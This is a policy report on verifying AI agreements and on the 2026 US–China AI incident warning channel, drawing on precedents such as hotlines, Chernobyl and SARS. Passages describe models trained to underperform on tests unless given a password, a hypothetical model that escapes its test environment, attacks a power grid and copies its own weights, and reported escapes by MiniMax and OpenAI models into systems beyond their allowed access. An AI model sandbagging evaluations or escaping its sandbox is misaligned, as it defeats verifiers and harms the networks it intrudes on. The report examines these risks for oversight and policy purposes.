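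Governments have taken such risks seriously before. When the United States considered giving Pakistan technology to secure its nuclear weapons, Pakistani officials worried that it might let Washington prevent them from using the weapons. In July 2025, after American lawmakers proposed location tracking, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in its H20 chips. Nvidia denied that the chips had backdoors. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. Leaving the off switch out of the monitoring equipment would be safer still, since a country that finds a violation can respond in other ways.

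### Why testing a model is harder than counting chips

Inspectors can agree on a count of chips, but their results may differ when they test whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, because those results depend on the questions, the tools the model may use and the skill of the testers. Scher and Thiergart identify three problems: confirming that the verifier has the right model, protecting both sides' secrets during the test, and ensuring that the test measures the danger it is meant to measure.

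Hashes can largely solve the first problem. If the weights in the test have the same hash as the weights serving customers, the two models are the same. The second problem is that the developer wants to inspect the test code in case it copies the weights, while the verifier wants to keep the questions secret in case the developer trains the model to pass. Harack and colleagues suggest letting both sides inspect the program that runs the test while the questions stay hidden inside the trusted data centre.

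The third problem has no comparable solution. A developer could train a model to fail dangerous tasks unless the user enters a password, so the model would seem harmless to a verifier without the password. A model that seems safe alone may also be dangerous when combined with others. A verifier can rerun a test to confirm that a model scored 3%, but that doesn't establish that a better test would have given the same result.

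People may have to judge uncertain cases, but their memories can't be erased as a computer's can. Harack and colleagues describe human assessors who would examine the evidence in a sealed facility and send out a single yes-or-no answer. In the most sensitive cases, the assessors might have to live in isolation for years, which Harack and colleagues consider unworkable in most situations.

### Military computing

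Governments may want to exempt military data centres altogether, but even a limited exemption could make an agreement ineffective. Exempting a fifth of the computing power at a site like Horinger would free 16,200 H100-equivalents from checks, enough to finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 90 days.

Harack and colleagues suggest putting some military chips in shipping containers. Inspectors from both countries would examine each container and seal it, and its owner would then move it to a secret location. Sensors inside would keep reporting that nobody had opened it or used the chips to break the rules. If contact stopped for longer than an agreed time, the owner would have to bring the container back for inspection.

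The reports could reveal a container's location. A rival might set off an electromagnetic pulse or a small tremor and note exactly when each container's sensors registered it. Shielding and less precise sensors would reduce this risk. Containers would also have to return to the inspection site for repairs, so armies would need spares. Harack and colleagues call the idea highly speculative.

They also describe a compromise in which armies would run finished models in the containers and train new ones only in large data centres whose locations both countries know. Each side could then watch the other's development without learning where its military systems operate. This would suit an agreement about training but reveal little about how an army uses AI in combat. Weapons are the one area where Harack and colleagues expect verification to remain limited even after five years of work.

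## The US–China channel for warning of AI incidents

If an American or Chinese AI system does something alarming by accident, that country's government can warn the other immediately, before anyone mistakes the accident for an attack. Such warnings can reduce one danger from AI without requiring any inspections. In September 2026 the two countries agreed to set up a channel for them, but they have published very little about how it will work.

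### What a warning can do without proof

A warning channel is a confidence-building measure. Such measures, which include hotlines and advance notice, are limited steps that reduce misunderstanding without proving compliance. The best-known example is the hotline that Washington and Moscow agreed on in June 1963, after messages during the Cuban missile crisis had taken hours to arrive. It used teleprinters rather than telephones because written messages leave less room for mistranslation.

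President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline in June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*. He told Moscow that the American aircraft heading for the area were going to help the ship. Soviet officers could not read the pilots' orders, but they could check the planes' movements against Johnson's explanation.

In a 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of nuclear war. The country whose weapon was involved also had to try to make it harmless. Both countries also promised to notify each other immediately if their missile-warning systems detected unidentified objects.

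These measures help when both governments want to avoid an unintended war, but they offer little protection against a government that wants to deceive, because it can send a false message or none at all.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The two governments had already agreed in November 2023 to hold formal talks on AI, and their delegations met in Geneva the following May. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls that meeting a mismatch. The Americans sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra (then at the White House) and a State Department official, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign-policy officials. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) judges the results modest.

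In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls this the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached by then. The Geneva channel did not continue after the change of American administration.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to open a new government dialogue on AI when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, according to *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (Zhu, 2026) in the state-run China Daily. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng held the main preparatory talks in New York on the weekend before Xi's return visit in September. Bessent proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. He said that "moving from opaque to more transparency" was very important for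 the world's two leading AI powers, according to *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026). Chinese state media reported only that the two men had discussed AI.

The talks did not cover the hardest subject, American controls on chip exports, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry described the New York meeting as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trade officials have the attention of both leaders, which may have helped them reach a deal quickly, but a channel they run could suffer in the next trade dispute.

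Trump and Xi approved the dialogue and the incident channel at the White House later that week. They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips.

### The two official texts

Each government published its own account of the September agreement. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American wording, and China issued a list of eight points of consensus.

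| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China–US AI dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next meeting | "By November 2026" | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For AI incidents |

The two texts match closely, and neither gives any detail about the channel. The most obvious difference is Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". The White House said both leaders had agreed to use it. China's Foreign Ministry said it respected the American term, but the Chinese list uses "artificial intelligence" throughout. The difference doesn't matter if "super intelligence" is only a new name for AI, but if American officials came to use it only for the most powerful systems, the two governments could disagree about whether the channel covers an incident with an ordinary model.

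The two governments also differ over what the dialogue should lead to. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Three days after Xi's visit ended, the Chinese spokesman Guo Jiakun said China was willing to keep talking to the United States but wanted the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI.

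### Whether the November round took place

It is unclear from public sources whether the dialogue met in November. The Korea Times took the White House's "next exchange" to mean the meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen. If so, the dialogue did meet, because the two presidents discussed AI. If the governments meant a separate meeting of officials, there is no public sign of one. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that the two governments had not announced a date for the talks.

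Bessent had raised expectations a week before Shenzhen. According to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. No such exchange appears in the accounts of the meeting, which differ in other ways too:

- Bessent said that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).
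- The Chinese account has Xi calling for more communication about AI's security risks and for AI to stay under human control, with no mention of military decisions (Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026)).
- Trump told NBC that both countries wanted "at least minimum guardrails" but that "we didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026)).

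None of these accounts mentions progress on the incident channel. Bessent's point about military decisions is broader than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But neither country could check from outside whether a human in the other had approved an attack.

The arrangement also depends heavily on Trump and Xi personally. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). What happened to the Geneva talks is a reason to give the channel permanent staff before either leader leaves office. The two expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

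### What Chernobyl and SARS changed

Two earlier warning systems grew out of disasters that a secretive government had tried to hide. In the first disaster, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine early on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government did not tell other countries. On the morning of 28 April, a worker's contaminated shoes set off an alarm at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, about 1,100 kilometres away. Swedish scientists traced the fallout to the Soviet Union, and their government asked Moscow for an explanation. That evening, Soviet television broadcast a short statement.

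In September, five months after the explosion, countries adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. A member must notify other countries "forthwith" if an accident releases radioactive material that could cross a border and affect their safety. Each member names a contact point that others can reach at any hour. The Soviet Union, the United States and China all joined. A government gave up little by joining, because its neighbours could measure the fallout anyway.

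The convention has not ended secrecy. In autumn 2017, stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, and scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large nuclear reprocessing plant. Russia denied responsibility and has never explained the release. The amounts reaching other countries were too small to harm anyone, so Russia could also argue that it had no duty to report.

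The second case was SARS, a new form of pneumonia that appeared in China's Guangdong province in November 2002. China did not report the outbreak to the World Health Organization (WHO) until February 2003, after rumours had reached the organisation. In April, Jiang Yanyong, a military surgeon, revealed that hospitals in Beijing were treating far more patients than the government had admitted. International rules at the time required countries to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever.

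New International Health Regulations, which countries adopted in 2005, replaced the list of diseases with four questions:

- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread abroad?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two is yes, the country must notify the WHO within 24 hours. The WHO can also act on unofficial reports, such as those from doctors or journalists. It asks the government concerned to confirm them, and the government must give a first reply within 24 hours.

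During the Covid-19 outbreak, the WHO's right to ask questions under these rules got it a much faster reply from China than in 2003, but not a complete one. On 31 December 2019 the WHO noticed a statement about pneumonia cases on the website of Wuhan's health authority. It asked China for information on 1 January and got an answer on 3 January, which was late. Chinese laboratories had decoded the virus's genome by then, but nobody published it until 11 January.

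### When nobody answers

A channel also fails if the recipient does not answer. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane, which made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan. The American ambassador spent hours trying to find Chinese officials who would take his calls. In 2008 the two defence ministries agreed to set up a direct telephone link. But when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China refused a call from the American defence secretary, saying that the United States had not created the right atmosphere for one.

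Chinese officials may stay silent because they lack authority to speak until their leaders settle on a position. China has also cut off military talks to show displeasure, as it did in August 2022 after then House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. Some Chinese analysts argue that dependable crisis links encourage American forces to take more risks near China. At the September 2026 summit the two countries agreed to sign a memorandum on military crisis communication, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), though the one-page Chinese statement gave few details.

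An AI channel could avoid part of this problem by working in writing, as the 1963 hotline did. A technical office could receive a warning and start protecting networks without waiting for a politician to agree to talk.

### What the documents leave open

The older agreements answered most of the questions that the AI channel leaves open.

| Question | 1971 accidents agreement | 1986 nuclear convention | 2005 health regulations | 2026 AI channel |
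|---|---|---|---|---|
| What must a country report? | Unexplained incidents that could risk nuclear war | Releases that may cross a border and affect safety | Events that meet two of four tests | Not public |
| How fast? | Immediately | "Forthwith" | Within 24 hours of assessing the event | No public deadline |
| Who handles the message? | The hotline, if urgent | A named contact, at any hour | A national office, at any hour | Not public |
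| What can the other side do? | Ask for information | Ask for more information | The WHO can use unofficial reports and demand a reply | Not public |

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted the day after the summit that it was unclear what kinds of notice each side would give. EconoTimes found that this was still unclear two months later. It reports that Bessent wants each government to notify the other quickly of a serious incident involving its own models. It also cites Christopher LaRoche's argument in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the countries lack a shared understanding of how to respond. The two governments may have settled some of these points in private.

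Open weights make the phrase "its own models" hard to interpret. If someone in Brazil downloads a DeepSeek model and it attacks an American bank, the Chinese government may know nothing about the attack. China could reasonably say it has nothing to report, even if American investigators had found a Chinese model operating in the bank's network.

### A model that escapes

Suppose an American company is testing an unreleased model's hacking skills. The model finds a flaw in the test environment, reaches the internet and breaks into the network of a Chinese power company. Chinese engineers see an intruder arriving from American servers and moving towards the grid's controls.

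Similar incidents have already happened. MiniMax reported that its M4 model had escaped a test environment and attacked the company's systems. OpenAI disclosed that in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Australia is not a party to the US–China channel, so the agreement would not have required anyone to warn it.

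In the Chinese case, the company must notice the escape and then tell the American government. California's 15-day deadline for most incident reports would be far too long here. American officials must then decide that the event warrants a warning and find someone in Beijing who can pass it to the power company. If trade officials run the channel, they may not be the people who defend networks.

China then has to decide whether to believe the message, since a government that was attacking on purpose could also call the intrusion an accident. A warning can be easier to believe if it arrives before China has noticed anything and includes a full list of the servers and accounts the model used. Attackers would rarely send such a warning, because it would ruin a real spying operation.

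The effect can be large. Suppose Chinese analysts would otherwise think an accident and an attack equally likely. They expect the United States to send an early, detailed warning in 60% of accidents but in only 5% of attacks. After such a warning, the chance that the intrusion is an accident is

0.6/(0.6 + 0.05) ≈ 92%.

An explanation that the United States gives only after China has complained is much weaker evidence of an accident than one given before. If the United States would give a late explanation in 90% of accidents and 60% of attacks, receiving one should raise China's estimate of the chance of an accident only from 50% to 60%.

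Once a country expects warnings, an accident that its rival fails to report looks more like an attack. With the same invented figures, if no early warning comes, the chance that an incident was an accident falls to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.95), or about 30%, compared with 50% without the channel. A channel that misses many accidents could therefore make some crises worse.

The contents of the warning again involve a trade-off between transparency and security. To fix the flaw the model exploited, China needs to know what it is, but the same information would let Chinese hackers exploit the flaw elsewhere. The United States could first tell China which product to disconnect, then send the details once a fix was ready.

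The problem is harder if the model has copied its own weights to a Chinese server. The United States would have to ask China to shut the machine down, which would reveal where to find a copy of a secret American model. Under the 1971 agreement, the owner of a stray weapon had to make it harmless. An American company could do that to the copy only by breaking into the Chinese network a second time. Unless the two governments agree in advance on how to erase such a copy, perhaps with engineers from both countries watching, the company will have a strong reason not to report the incident.

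### A first step or a substitute

Supporters of the channel can argue that warnings prepare the way for verification. EconoTimes cites Kyle Chan's suggestion that cooperation could start with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. American and Soviet experience offers some support. In 1987 the two countries agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers to exchange notices, and the centers soon carried the messages required for INF Treaty inspections. Notification can also outlast verification. When Russia suspended New START in 2023, it said it would keep giving notice of missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement.

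But 25 years passed between the hotline agreement and the first inspections under the INF Treaty, and the breakthrough came only after Gorbachev took power. A country can also use notices to hide cheating. In 1986, members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed to exchange information about their laboratories each year as a confidence-building measure. The Soviet Union filed its reports while hiding Biopreparat's weapons work.

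The AI channel could become a substitute for limits on AI, because it lets both presidents point to cooperation without restricting what their countries build. Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain the technology (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). With no limits in force, the two countries have almost nothing to verify, and officials could spend years improving the channel while the race continues.

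The channel is still worth having, because misreading an accident could be disastrous even if the two countries never agree on limits. It would also help with verification if they defined a reportable incident, kept computer logs that can support a warning, and gave each side a right to ask questions, since inspectors would need these too. A phone line that either side can ignore would bring them no closer to inspections, and joint research on verification would probably do more than that.
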